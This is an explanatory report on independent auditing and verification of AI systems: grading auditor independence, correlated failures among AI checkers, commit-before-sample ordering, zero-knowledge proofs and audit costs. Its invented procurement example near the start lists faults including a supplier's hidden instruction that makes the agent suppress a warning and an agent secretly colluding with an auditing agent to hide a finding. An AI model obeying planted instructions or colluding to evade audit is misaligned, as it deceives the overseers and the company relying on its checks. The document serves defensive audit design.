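Ghanem and Al-Bander's ranking of evidence is part of a method for grading the independence of a whole audit. They grade the audit from 0 to 3 on each of three questions: who controls the auditor, which components the auditor shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence without detection.

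| Grade | Control of the auditor | Shared components | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model, prompts, guardrails, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Different model version, but shared tools, guardrails or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party pays | Different model family, vendor and tools; at most a shared cloud | Signed records whose fingerprints an outside witness holds |
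| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the auditor | No shared AI component, and a separate route to the data | Records made in attested hardware |

Accenture, which Anthropic pays directly, could get at most 2 for control. If the operator or the auditor won't disclose which components it uses, the grade for shared components can't exceed 1.

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. Someone who wants an undeserved clean report has to defeat only one safeguard, because a captured auditor can sign anything, an auditor built on the same model may miss whatever the agent missed, and altered records can support any account of events. If a regulator appoints an auditor that uses the audited agent's model and relies on the agent's own account of what it did, the audit still gets 0.

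For the most important checks, Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend a deterministic verifier, an ordinary program that applies fixed rules. It shares no training data or guardrails with the agent, but it may still read incomplete records through the same faulty connection, or apply a rule that someone specified wrongly for both. It also finds only the kinds of fault its rules cover.

### Three audits of a procurement agent

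Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the grades to an invented AI agent that compares a company's invoices with its purchase orders and records of goods received, and flags any mismatch. They consider four faults:

- A supplier hides an instruction in a note, which makes the agent suppress a warning.
- The agent accepts a duplicate invoice with altered payee details.
- Someone at the company rewrites the log of warnings afterwards.
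- The agent secretly cooperates with an auditing agent to suppress a finding.

In the first configuration, self-attestation, the agent writes a monthly report on its own warnings. This configuration scores 0 on all three questions. Nothing connects the report to what happened, so no one would notice if the log were rewritten.

The second is an internal audit, in which the company's auditors use another agent to repeat the comparisons from the provider's logs. This agent uses the same model family and connecting software as the first, so an instruction that misled one is likely to mislead the other. Someone with access to the host machine could also rewrite the logs. The grades are 1 for control, 0 for shared components and 1 for evidence, so the result is still 0.

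In the third configuration, an outside firm paid by the company repeats the comparisons with another vendor's model and a deterministic verifier. The procurement agent runs in a trusted execution environment, which signs a record of each action for a log that has an outside witness. The verifier detects duplicate invoices, and rewriting the log would break its proofs. The grades are 2, 3 and 3, so the result is 2. Only changing who appoints and pays the auditor could raise that result.

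The model then estimates how likely each configuration is to find and report a fault the agent missed. The worst case is the fault the audit is least likely to report, which a well-informed cheat would choose.

| Fault | Self-attestation | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | 0% | 5.9% | 77.3% |
| Duplicate invoice | 0% | 5.9% | 90.0% |
| Rewritten log | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |
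| Secret cooperation | 0% | 0% | 77.3% |
| Worst case | 0% | 0% | 77.3% |

#### Where the percentages come from

These percentages are consequences of parameters that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, and they don't measure any real audit. For the internal audit, the calculation is as follows:

1. The procurement agent and the auditing agent each miss 10% of faults.
2. For 90% of the faults that the auditing agent misses, the cause is one that affects both agents. It therefore catches only 9.9% of the faults that the procurement agent missed.
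3. The internal team reports 60% of what the auditing agent finds, and 0.6 × 9.9% = 5.9%.

If only 5% of the misses have a shared cause, the external auditor catches 85.9% of the faults that the agent missed. The auditor reports 90% of its findings, so it reports 77.3% of the faults that the agent missed (0.9 × 85.9%).

The internal audit's 5.9% ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% when the assumptions vary within the paper's plausible range. The external audit's worst case falls to 45.8% if the verifier helps only with the faults its rules cover. The model also leaves out anything human auditors discover for themselves, so it does not estimate how well a real internal audit department would do.

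The internal audit's worst case is zero whatever these percentages are, because it rests on the assumption that a rewritten log and secret cooperation leave no usable evidence in logs that the company can alter. Under that assumption, a better auditor reading the same logs would also find nothing.

An external firm that uses the agent's own model family on tamper-evident records has a worst case of 8.9%, while an internal team that uses different components and attested records reaches 51.6%. In this model, changing the auditor's software improves the result more than hiring an outside firm. But this result depends on the internal team still reporting 60% of its findings, and a company determined to hide a fault could make that share much lower.

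The lowest grade can also be misleading. That internal team gets 1 overall and would fail the proposed minimum for high-risk uses, which is 2 on every question. Yet an audit that just meets the minimum has a worst case of only 45.8%. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades, and they treat their minimums as provisional until someone tests them. Averaging the grades would be worse, because the average overstated the model's worst-case protection in 92% of the 64 possible combinations, compared with 27% for the lowest grade.

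### Whether some faults escape every checker

Under the model's assumptions, some faults defeat every checker that has the same components as the audited agent. With a miss rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.4375, these make up 4.6% of all faults, and at least that share escapes however many checkers of the same kind are added. Ghanem and Al-Bander concluded that one checker with different components could be better than any number of similar ones.

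Taiko Toeda, who replicated Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, objected that the correlation between two checkers does not determine the floor. The same correlation could arise if faults ranged from easy to hard and there were none that every checker was certain to miss. Ghanem and Al-Bander now report both possibilities. The percentages below are the shares of faults that every reviewer misses.

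| Reviewers | Some faults defeat everyone | Faults range from easy to hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| 2 | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | 4.64% | 0.94% |

If faults range from easy to hard, nine correlated reviewers miss about as many as two independent ones would. The highest floor on the miss rate consistent with the authors' figures is 4.6%, but the true floor could be zero. Testing whether there is a floor requires panels of at least three reviewers. The authors still expect one if, for instance, a single hidden instruction can mislead every model in a family.

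They also agree with Toeda that the 1% figure for two independent reviewers is an ideal. In their model, the agent and one auditor together miss 4.91% of faults if the auditor's grade for shared components is 2, and 1.41% if it is 3.

Kohli's results provide a rough test. His judges had an average error rate of about 32.5% and a correlation of 0.391. With those figures, the whole panel would be wrong on about 158 items in 1,000 if there are some items that every judge gets wrong, and on about 47 if items range smoothly from easy to hard. Kohli counted 51, which supports Toeda's alternative. A floor could still exist in audits, because the calculation treats all nine judges as equally accurate and labelling sentences is a different task from auditing an agent.

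Engineers encountered correlated failures long before AI judges existed. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs that people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Later theorists attributed such failures to difficult inputs, which can cause several programs to fail even if they share no code.

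### When another check makes things worse

Ghanem and Al-Bander's model counts only missed faults, so more auditing always looks better under it. They acknowledge that it leaves out the harm from false alarms, and cite Toeda's *What Two Gates Buy You* (2026), which analyses two checks in sequence. By their account, Toeda's result is that if the second check misses the same faults as the first and causes any friction at all, the error rate among items that pass both checks is higher than it would be with one check.

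Suppose an agent prepares 1,000 payments, 100 of them faulty. The first check stops 90 faulty payments and approves the other 10 along with all 900 sound ones, so 10 of the 910 approved payments are faulty, or 1.10%. A second check misses the same 10 and delays 45 sound payments by wrongly stopping them. Now 10 of the 865 approved payments are faulty, or 1.16%. If staff review the 45 stopped payments and release them, the error rate returns to 1.10%, but the company has paid for the extra work.

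A second check lowers the error rate only if it stops a larger share of the remaining faulty items than of the sound ones. The same-family agent in the internal audit catches about 10% of the faults the first agent missed, so it helps only if it stops less than about 10% of sound payments. An independent checker with a 10% miss rate would catch 90% of those faults, so it could stop a much larger share of sound payments and still lower the error rate.

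False alarms also add up when any one checker can stop an item. Three independent checkers that each wrongly stop 5% of sound items would together stop about 14% of them. A majority vote would prevent most of these false alarms, but it would also let two mistaken checkers overrule a correct one. Removing a judge from Kohli's panel improved the panel's accuracy in six of nine cases, and removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it by 1.3 points.

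Redundant checks can also make people too confident. Hossain and colleagues gave ten judges sets of 100 pairs of answers and tested whether the judges significantly preferred one side. One test counted all 1,000 votes as separate evidence, and another counted each pair once. In 28% of the sets for one category of question, the preference was significant on the first test but not the second. For mathematics, this happened in at most 2% of the sets.

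Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend that an audit report give both the auditor's false-alarm rate and the smallest fault the auditor can reliably detect, wherever the auditor's performance has been measured. The false-alarm rate matters because a checker could catch every fault by flagging everything. Certisyn, a verification company, has published both kinds of measurement for its own tool. The tool raised no false alarms on 60 clean cases, though a sample that small is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of almost 5%.

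## Which checks must come first

Some steps in an assurance chain have to happen in a particular order. The parties have to fix the claim and the decision rule before anyone reads the records. A witness has to record events as they happen. The operator has to commit to its records before it learns which ones the auditor will sample, and the analyst has to authenticate evidence before basing a conclusion on it. Other checks can run in any order or at the same time, and their order affects only the expense.

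### Fixing the claim and the decision rule

An operator that reads its records before making a claim can pick one that the records happen to support. Suppose its agent sent unapproved emails in every month of last year except June. The operator could truthfully claim that a person approved every email in June, and an auditor would have to agree. The operator loses this option if the customer picks the month, or if the claim has to cover a month that hasn't started yet.

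Auditors can mislead themselves in a similar way. Dai and colleagues wrote some of their exemptions after seeing the records, so for a fair test they had to settle every rule and then collect new runs. Parties who discover their decision rule is badly worded can still change it, but they should test the new version on records nobody has examined.

### Recording events as they happen

Suppose an operator deletes an email from its log on Monday and gives the log's fingerprint to an outside party on Tuesday. The fingerprint will match the altered log, so the late fingerprint makes a false record look more reliable.

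Likewise, a fingerprint of the OpenAI agents' message board could not have exposed changes agents had made before OpenAI lodged the fingerprint. Someone therefore has to decide what to record before knowing which events people will dispute.

### Committing before the auditor draws a sample

An auditor who can't check every record checks a sample. Suppose a log has 1,000 entries, 50 of them false, and the auditor tells the operator which 20 to produce. The operator can correct any false entries among those 20 and leave the rest alone. If the operator had given an outside party a fingerprint of every entry before learning which ones the auditor wanted, the corrected entries would no longer match their fingerprints.

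Election officials have the same problem when they audit a count. In a risk-limiting audit, they examine randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong statistical evidence that the reported winner won. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) explains that if they compare individual ballots with the electronic count, the voting system must first commit to how it read each ballot. According to *MERGE* (2024), an audit without this commitment may not limit the risk of confirming a wrong result.

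Nobody should be able to influence the draw either. Officials can throw dice in public to produce a seed, the starting number for a random selection. *Assessing the accuracy of the Australian Senate count* (2022) recommends that the electoral commission commit in advance to a method for choosing the seed. The commission should also publish the program that turns the seed into a list of ballots, so that observers can repeat the selection. *SOBA* (2011), a design for ballot audits, allows officials to select the seed only once. Otherwise, they could keep redrawing it until the sample missed the faulty ballots.

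*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same order to check companies that sell access to AI models, which might secretly answer with a cheaper model than the customer paid for. The auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's. With each answer, the company commits to the numerical scores from which its model chose the words. The auditor reveals which requests were tests only after the company has committed, then asks for proof of how closely those scores match the advertised model's. A company that could recognise the tests in advance would use the advertised model only for them.

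#### Deriving the sample from the commitment

A fixed formula can use the commitment itself to choose the sample of items the operator must prove, so the check needs no dice or outside random number. The operator can't tell which items are in the sample until it has computed the commitment. But if the sample would expose a false item, the operator can discard that commitment and make another.

Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, measured how easily this attack works. They divide the computation behind an AI model's answer into chunks. The operator commits to the values that pass between chunks, then produces a cryptographic proof that it computed the sampled chunks correctly. If b out of M chunks are invalid and the auditor samples s, the chance that the sample misses every invalid chunk is:

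q = C(M − b, s) / C(M, s)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A cheat who can keep trying needs 1/q attempts on average, and the measured averages matched this.

In the experiment, which used the small model GPT-2, the auditor could sample from 25 chunks, and one false value made two of them invalid. If the auditor samples 20 of the 25, the chance of missing both invalid chunks is 1 in 30, so a cheating operator would need 30 attempts on average. Each attempt took about 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop, so 30 would take less than half a second. If a random number from outside determines the sample after the operator has committed, the operator has only one attempt and a 1 in 30 chance of escaping detection.

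This protection requires the auditor to accept exactly one commitment per request. An operator would regain its advantage if it could register several commitments and choose among them after seeing the random number, or if it could restart the request. The operator might also refuse to continue when it sees an unfavourable sample, so the parties need to agree beforehand how to treat a refusal. Lim and Yong leave these arrangements to whoever runs the service. They measured the system's speed without an outside random number.

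### Authenticating evidence before drawing a conclusion

An auditor who relies on unauthenticated records could clear a dishonest operator because of a forged log, or condemn an honest one because a rival forged an email. Ghanem and Al-Bander set out an audit in seven steps, in which the auditor grades the evidence before a named person signs the conclusion. For records from attested hardware, the auditor does the following:

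- compares the attestation with the published fingerprint of the agent's code and settings
- confirms that the key used to sign the records belongs to that attested code
- checks the signature on each record
- checks that each record is in the log, and that nobody has removed or changed earlier entries

The auditor can do these checks in any order, but a record needs to pass all of them to get the highest grade. For example, a valid signature proves little by itself, because the operator could have signed a false record with a different key. The evidence as a whole gets the grade of the weakest record the conclusion depends on.

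Election officials use a compliance audit to check matters such as the physical security of the ballots and whether every ballot is accounted for. *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2023) notes that officials usually check the number of ballots before sampling begins for the risk-limiting audit. In principle they could check it afterwards, if nobody confirmed the result until both audits were finished. But if the compliance audit found a problem, they might have to repeat the sampling.

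The order of checks is stricter when someone will act on the conclusion and can't undo the action. An iPhone has to check a server's attestation before sending a user's data, because it can't take the data back.

### Checks that can run in any order

An analyst comparing an agent's log with an independent record can look for either omissions or inventions first, because neither search depends on the other's result. The analyst can also repeat both searches later if someone has preserved the records.

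Separate teams can test a claim at the same time. One might rerun the company's own safety test while another designs a new one. However, each team should reach a verdict before it learns what the others found. *VeriLLM* (2025), a design for checking answers from AI models that run on a network of computers, enforces this with commitments. Each checker publishes a fingerprint of its verdict combined with a random number r:

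c = H(verdict, r)

Once the checkers have committed, they reveal their verdicts and random numbers. Without the random numbers, anyone could compute the fingerprints of "pass" and "fail" and see which one matched. METR took a simpler precaution at Anthropic by arranging interviews with employees who had not seen the company's answers to METR's questions.

The six layers that Baker and colleagues propose for international agreements have no fixed order, because each could in principle verify the whole agreement. Inspectors might interview staff before or after they analyse network traffic. But network taps and power sensors must be in place before a training run starts, whereas interviews can wait until it ends.

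### Stopping early and going back for more evidence

Under Zhao's rule, a single unapproved email contradicts the March claim, so an auditor who has authenticated the evidence and only needs a verdict can stop there. The auditor won't then know how many other violations there were or what caused them. That may not matter to a customer who has already decided to reject the claim, but it will matter to an operator trying to fix the fault.

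Zhao's rule doesn't allow an auditor to support the claim early, because the next email might be unapproved. In a risk-limiting audit, officials can stop before counting every ballot because they agree in advance to accept a small, stated risk of confirming the wrong winner. As *MERGE* describes it, they either accept the result and stop, or draw more ballots, add them to the sample and recalculate the risk. The calculation has to account for these repeated looks at the data. Otherwise, an auditor who kept sampling until the figures looked good would confirm false claims more often than the stated risk suggests.

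Analysts may also request more evidence after a new finding, as when METR and Redwood Research asked OpenAI for further transcripts. By then the operator knows which records matter and has a reason to alter them. Its original commitment should therefore cover every record that might become relevant.

Lim and Yong's design lets the auditor return in this way. At the start, the operator commits to the values between all the chunks and can't change them afterward, so the auditor can later demand proof of more chunks, or all of them. To respond, the operator must have kept the details of the computation and must prepare a new proof. The researchers checked all 47 chunks for a model with 1.1 billion parameters, but did not do a full check for their largest model, which had 70 billion.

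### The cheapest order for the remaining checks

Suppose an auditor has several checks that can run in any order, and the customer will reject a claim that fails any of them. The auditor can stop at the first failure. If the results are independent, the lowest average cost comes from running the checks in rising order of this ratio:

cost of the check ÷ probability that the claim fails it

*Time-critical testing and search problems* (Agnetis, Hermans and colleagues, 2021) traces the rule to separate work by Mitten (1960), Boothroyd (1960) and Kadane (1969). The rule follows from comparing two consecutive checks. Suppose check A costs a and fails a claim with probability f, and check B costs b and fails it with probability g.

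- A first: a + (1 − f)b
- B first: b + (1 − g)a

Running check A before check B is cheaper when a/f is less than b/g. Repeatedly swapping neighbouring checks that are in the wrong order sorts the whole list by this ratio, from lowest to highest.

In an invented example, three checks cost 1, 10 and 100 units, and claims fail them with probabilities of 5%, 20% and 30%. The ratios are 20, 50 and about 333, so the cheapest check should come first. The auditor always pays for the first check, but pays for the others only if the claim has passed every earlier one:

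- Cheapest first: 1 + 0.95 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.80 × 100 = 86.5
- Most expensive first: 100 + 0.70 × 10 + 0.70 × 0.80 × 1 = 107.56

| Order of checks, by cost | Average for all claims | Average for claims that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 10, 100 | 86.5 | 58.6 |
| 10, 1, 100 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| 10, 100, 1 | 90.6 | 67.3 |
| 1, 100, 10 | 102.7 | 93.2 |
| 100, 1, 10 | 107.4 | 103.2 |
| 100, 10, 1 | 107.6 | 103.6 |

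A claim that passes every check costs 111 units to verify, whatever order the checks run in. About 53% of the claims in this example pass every check, so a good order saves money only on the other 47%. Nearly all the saving comes from leaving the 100-unit check until last. Swapping the two cheaper checks changes the average cost by only 0.3 units.

The check that takes the fewest units shouldn't always come first. If only 2% of claims failed the 10-unit check, its ratio would be 500, so it should run after the 100-unit check. The average would then be 102.7 units, compared with 103.6 if the checks ran in order from fewest units to most.

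#### Deadlines and required sequences

Running checks simultaneously is faster but usually costs more, because the auditor may pay for a check that an earlier failure would have made unnecessary. In the example, running the two cheaper checks together raises the average cost from 86.5 to 87 units, and running all three together raises it to 111. Agnetis and colleagues show that a deadline is the only reason to run tests simultaneously in their model, which has no shared set-up costs. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) also reviews models with a fixed cost for each batch of tests. For instance, an auditor who must travel to a company's offices might save money by doing several checks in one visit.

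The auditor can't use the ratio rule to override a necessary order. Suppose an auditor has to authenticate a log before comparing it with another record. Authentication costs 2 units and fails 0.5% of the time, so its ratio is 400, and the rule would place it after the 100-unit check. But the comparison costs 10 units and fails 20% of the time, and it can't start until authentication is finished. The auditor should treat the pair as one check:

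(2 + 0.995 × 10) ÷ (1 − 0.995 × 0.80) ≈ 59

Both should therefore come before the 100-unit check. Agnetis and colleagues note that when the rules about which checks must precede others are complicated, finding the cheapest order is NP-hard, meaning that no known efficient method always finds it.

#### Correlated results

The ratio rule assumes that passing one check doesn't change the chance of failing another. AI checkers that make the same mistakes violate this assumption. Suppose the auditor adds a second 10-unit check that uses a similar AI model and fails exactly the same 20% of claims as the first. Its ratio is also 50, so the rule would place it before the 100-unit check. But any claim that reaches it has already passed the first check and is certain to pass again, so the extra check raises the average cost from 86.5 to 94.1 units without finding anything. Running it last would reduce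 the average to 91.8, and leaving it out would return it to 86.5.

The auditor therefore needs to know how often claims fail each check after passing the earlier ones. If there are only a few checks, the auditor can use those rates to calculate the cost of every order. Ünlüyurt reports that the general problem with correlated results is NP-complete, though researchers have found a method whose average cost is at most four times the lowest possible.

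The rule still holds under one kind of dependence. If investigators know that exactly one of several possible causes explains a failure, and they search until they find it, they should examine the causes in increasing order of cost divided by probability.

Auditors have to estimate the probabilities, and Ünlüyurt found few applied studies that used real data. *Distributionally Robust k-of-n Sequential Testing* (2026) addresses uncertain probabilities with a method whose worst-case average cost is at most twice the best achievable. An operator can also change the probabilities deliberately. If it knows that the auditor always starts with the cheap checks, it can focus on passing those, and the auditor will then need to run the expensive check more often than estimated.

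## What full verification costs

Stopping at the first failed check saves money on false claims, but a true claim has to pass every check. The cost of confirming it depends on how much the auditor examines. Full verification, the most an auditor could do, requires three things:

- An independent record covers every relevant event.
- Someone outside the operator authenticates every record.
- Someone other than the operator repeats every important result.

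Suppose an operator claims that its advertised model, rather than a cheaper one, answered every request in March. Full verification would require an outside record of all the requests and answers, a check that nobody had altered the record, and a second run of the model on every request. This takes computing power, skilled labour and time. It also exposes secrets and personal data, because whoever reruns the model needs access to it and to the users' requests.

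### Signing and authenticating records

Authentication requires fewer resources than any other part of full verification. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) measures the overhead of issuing a signed receipt for every decision. The prototype checks each request to an AI system against a fixed policy, logs the decision and returns a receipt, which the caller can later use to demand the matching record. The figures below are for one Apple M4 Pro computer running four threads.

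| What happens before the system replies | Median time | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check only | 0.9 microseconds | 1,717,597 |
| Policy check and a signed record that a crash could erase | 142 microseconds | 27,193 |
| Policy check and a signed record saved to disk | 16 milliseconds | About 242 |

Even the slowest option, a 16-millisecond wait, would add only about 1% to the 1.37 seconds each request took in the *VeriLLM* tests. The limit on requests per second matters more to a busy service. Beshane's design writes records one at a time to keep them in a single numbered sequence, so going from one thread to eight left the rate at about 243 a second and made each request wait longer. An operator with more traffic could run several logs, but an auditor would then have to confirm that the operator had handed over all of them.

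Authenticating the records later takes very little computing. The prototype sealed 100,000 records under one signed fingerprint in 97 milliseconds and took about 4 microseconds to confirm that a record belonged to the batch. *Building Trust in Autonomous Commerce* (2026) reports 6 to 12 microseconds for the same kind of check. At these speeds, one computer could authenticate a million records in under a minute.

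Beshane tested one simple policy on one machine, without a network. The prototype replaces an earlier design whose released code did not reproduce the speeds Beshane published, so independent measurements would be useful. A signature also can't show that the model ran as the record describes. To show that, someone has to repeat the calculation, or the operator has to supply other evidence, such as a cryptographic proof.

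### Repeating the operator's work

A checker without such evidence has to repeat the computation to confirm a result. If a training run used $100 million of computing, repeating it would cost roughly another $100 million. It could cost far more if the checker distrusts the operator's type of chip and has to emulate it in software. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues put the overhead of emulating an AI chip at around 10,000 times, which makes emulation practical only for very small tests.

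Checking a model's answer to a user can take less time than producing it. A model generates text one token at a time, but a checker who has the finished text can process all the tokens at once. In *VeriLLM*, where the checkers hold copies of the model, verification accounts for 3.5% of the time per request in one breakdown and 0.78% of inference time in another. Neither figure applies if the operator won't share the model.

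The checker's result also has to match the operator's. Checkers usually have to tolerate small differences, which a cheat can use to hide a message or an altered program. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that a checker can reproduce the output of common AI software exactly, even on a different model of NVIDIA chip. This requires the operator to keep enough information about each run and the software to avoid certain operations, but it doesn't have to slow the service down.

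Recording every event may also require new equipment. Baker and colleagues think precise monitoring under an agreement between countries could take a sensor or network tap for every AI chip in a data centre, or millions of devices. Inspectors could use fewer if they accepted larger errors. Relying on the chips' own security features would avoid the extra devices, but if those features failed, replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

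### Cryptographic proofs

An operator can use a zero-knowledge proof to show, without revealing the model's weights, that a specified calculation produced a result. Anyone can check the proof in milliseconds or seconds, but producing it takes the operator much longer than the original calculation.

*zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) compared the time needed to run a model with the time needed to prove its output, using the same 192-core machine. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, produced a response in 94.55 milliseconds. An existing proof system then needed 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens, about 1,560 times as long. The researchers sped up proving by as much as 6.84 times by splitting the proof into parts that run simultaneously, but a proof would still take more than 200 times as long as the response.

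Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, collected figures for larger models. One system needs 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Another needs two to four minutes to prove one step of fine-tuning, which is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. The review gives several reasons for the expense:

- AI chips are fast because they work with short numbers of 8 or 16 bits. Proofs use a different arithmetic, on numbers of up to about 256 bits.
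- The proof has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, the proof system allocated about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total.
- The operator has to commit to those values, move them in and out of memory, and retrieve some of them later to answer the checker's questions.

Published estimates differ widely, partly because they count different things. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days to prove, plus 23 days to prepare the commitments. The 18 days come from counting 803 seconds, the time to prove one pass through the model, for every token. Xia and colleagues divide the same 803 seconds among the 2,048 tokens in the pass, which gives 0.39 seconds per token. They also describe newer systems that prove a whole generated answer at once, so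 the 18-day estimate is a poor guide to current methods.

General-purpose proof systems, which can handle any program, are slower still. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) puts their overhead at 100,000 to 1,000,000 times ordinary execution. By contrast, the vendor Attestable claims to prove 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one chip. That would be about 20 times as fast per token as the 13-billion-parameter figure, which came from an older chip. Xia and colleagues include the claim but note that it comes from a company blog post that was not peer-reviewed.

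A proof may also concern a slightly different model from the one that serves users. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that most full proof systems first convert a model to whole-number arithmetic. The converted model's output can differ from the real service's, so an honest operator may be unable to prove an answer it actually gave. The fastest of these systems known to Song takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as an ordinary server takes to process the input.

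Operators can reduce the cost by accepting weaker guarantees. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the operator commits to the model's internal values and then reveals only some of them. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 388.3 seconds for a full proof. The method assumes that a checker can distinguish the values of an honest run from those of a dishonest one. Sealed hardware also costs less than a full proof, but users have to trust the hardware maker. In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, it roughly doubled the cost of running a model on ordinary processors.

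Full proofs are still mostly a research method. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined four vendors and found that none offered proofs of AI answers as a product. It concluded that the method needs more research and development before operators can use it for leading models.

### What sampling saves

An auditor who can't afford to repeat everything can repeat a random sample. If a share f of the records violates the rule, the chance that n randomly chosen records include at least one violation is:

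1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Each record is clean with probability 1 − f, so the whole sample is clean with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The table gives the sample size an auditor needs for a 95% chance of finding a violation.

| Share of records that violate the rule | Records to check |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The required sample size grows about tenfold when violations become ten times rarer, but it barely depends on the number of records when that number is large. If the operator in the March example gave a million answers, re-running only 299 of them would save 99.97% of the computing. If all 299 matched, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that less than 1% of the recorded answers came from another model, though almost 10,000 could still have been substituted.

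The same arithmetic applies to training. Suppose the operator saves enough checkpoints to divide a run into 1,000 segments, and inspectors repeat 50 of them, using 5% of the original computing. If 100 segments are false, the inspectors have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one.

#### Allowing for repeated attempts

These figures assume that the operator can't discard an unfavourable sample and try again. If it can, the auditor needs a much larger sample. Song's design, which proves only randomly chosen parts of each answer's computation, accounts for up to 2⁶⁴ attempts.

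At its default setting, the design is meant to catch an operator that falsifies at least half of the computation. An ordinary audit would need five samples for a 95% chance of catching it. Song uses 105 samples in each of three groups, 315 in all. The chance that 105 samples all miss the falsified part is 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so even if the operator makes 2⁶⁴ attempts, its overall chance of success is at most 2⁻⁴¹.

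An operator that falsified slightly less than half could pass every time. Lowering the threshold to 10% raises the number of samples to 2,073, and the proof then takes about 6.6 times the resources. Even with 153 samples, a looser error target and a random seed from outside, the proof for a small model (0.6 billion parameters) took 450 seconds on a graphics processor.

#### Where sampling fails

Random sampling is a poor way to find a single catastrophic event. If one of a million emails contains stolen model weights, a random sample of 299 has a 0.03% chance of including it. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would need to check 950,000 emails. A better plan would be to run a quick automatic test on every email, such as one for unusually large attachments, and do thorough checks only on the emails it flags.

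Baker and colleagues describe a similar problem with training records. A country could join parts of different training runs and declare the result as a single run. Only the joins would be false, so rerunning random segments would probably miss them. They therefore recommend checking every segment with tests that take little compute, such as looking for abrupt jumps in how much the weights change.

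A sample also cannot include an event that nobody recorded. If an agent's log may leave out emails, the auditor has to draw the sample from a more complete record, such as the mail gateway's, and look for each sampled email in the agent's log.

### Skilled labour

Computing can't replace the people who decide what to test and whether the evidence supports the claim. Recent reviews show roughly how much work this takes, although none was a full verification. NCC Group's review of one WhatsApp feature took 115 person-days, and Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI could take up to 24 person-months. An estimate based only on working hours can also miss a large cost, such as the free use of OpenAI's models in the Hugging Face investigation.

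An evaluator's budget is a poor guide to what an audit costs, because it usually covers other work too. According to METR's *Why donate?*, donations have supported its *Frontier Risk Report*, but also research on the length of tasks AI agents can complete and a trial of how AI tools affect programmers. Dividing METR's income by the number of reviews it publishes would overstate the cost of a review. The result could also leave out computing or staff time that a company contributes for free.

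A full audit also needs many kinds of expertise. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs every role the development team has, because auditors can't assess the work of a role their own team lacks. The audit team could be smaller than the developer's, but it would still need a wide range of roles. By Baker and colleagues' count, OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not including Microsoft's staff.

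Chiodo also argues that a million documents are no more useful to an auditor than none, because auditors mainly need access to people. If he is right, a company can't reduce the labour much by handing over more files. Interviews take up the time of the company's own experts too, which an auditor's invoice would not include.

AI models can do some of the reading, as Rowstron's examiner did, but they make mistakes, so an operator or customer who needs a dependable result still has to pay for human checks.

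### Delay

More chips can sometimes shorten an audit. The operator has to train a model in sequence, but a checker with saved checkpoints can repeat many segments of the training run at the same time. Finishing in a tenth of the time takes ten times as many chips. If the checker rents them by the hour, the bill stays about the same. But a checker who distrusts every outside supplier has to build a secure cluster, and a cluster ten times as large costs roughly ten times as much.

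Some checks don't speed up in this way. In Sanjaya and colleagues' tests, the existing proof system stopped getting faster beyond 16 threads because the extra threads were waiting for data from memory. Splitting the proof into 12 parts and running it on 192 cores made it only 4.83 times as fast as before. Human work has limits too, because extra auditors can't all interview the same engineer at once.

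The acceptable delay depends on what happens while the check is running. A customer who wants to know whether an operator used the right model last month can wait for a proof, but someone about to act on a medical answer may not have even two minutes. Song's design produces proofs in the background after the user has the answer. This keeps the service fast, but by the time a check fails, the user may already have relied on a false answer.

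A slow audit can also be out of date by the time it is published. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, its software or its users' behaviour can make a finding misleading within days or weeks. They propose examining slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, reviewing major changes as they happen, and monitoring the rest automatically. This keeps the findings current, but the operator has to pay for some verification all year.

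### Exposing secrets and personal data

To repeat an operator's work, a checker needs access to the model, its software and its inputs. Each extra copy of the weights creates another opportunity for theft, and users may not want an auditor to read their requests. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. For material too sensitive to share even this way, an AI system could supply a summary or analysis, but the auditors would have to trust the system's account.

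Baker and colleagues compare three ways of running confidential tests:

- A fixed program can return a single yes or no, so it reveals very little, but its designers have to foresee every trick.
- Human auditors can invent new tests as they learn more. They also remember what they see, and a country might want them physically isolated.
- AI auditors could adapt their tests too, and someone could wipe their memory afterwards. It isn't clear when they will be reliable enough.

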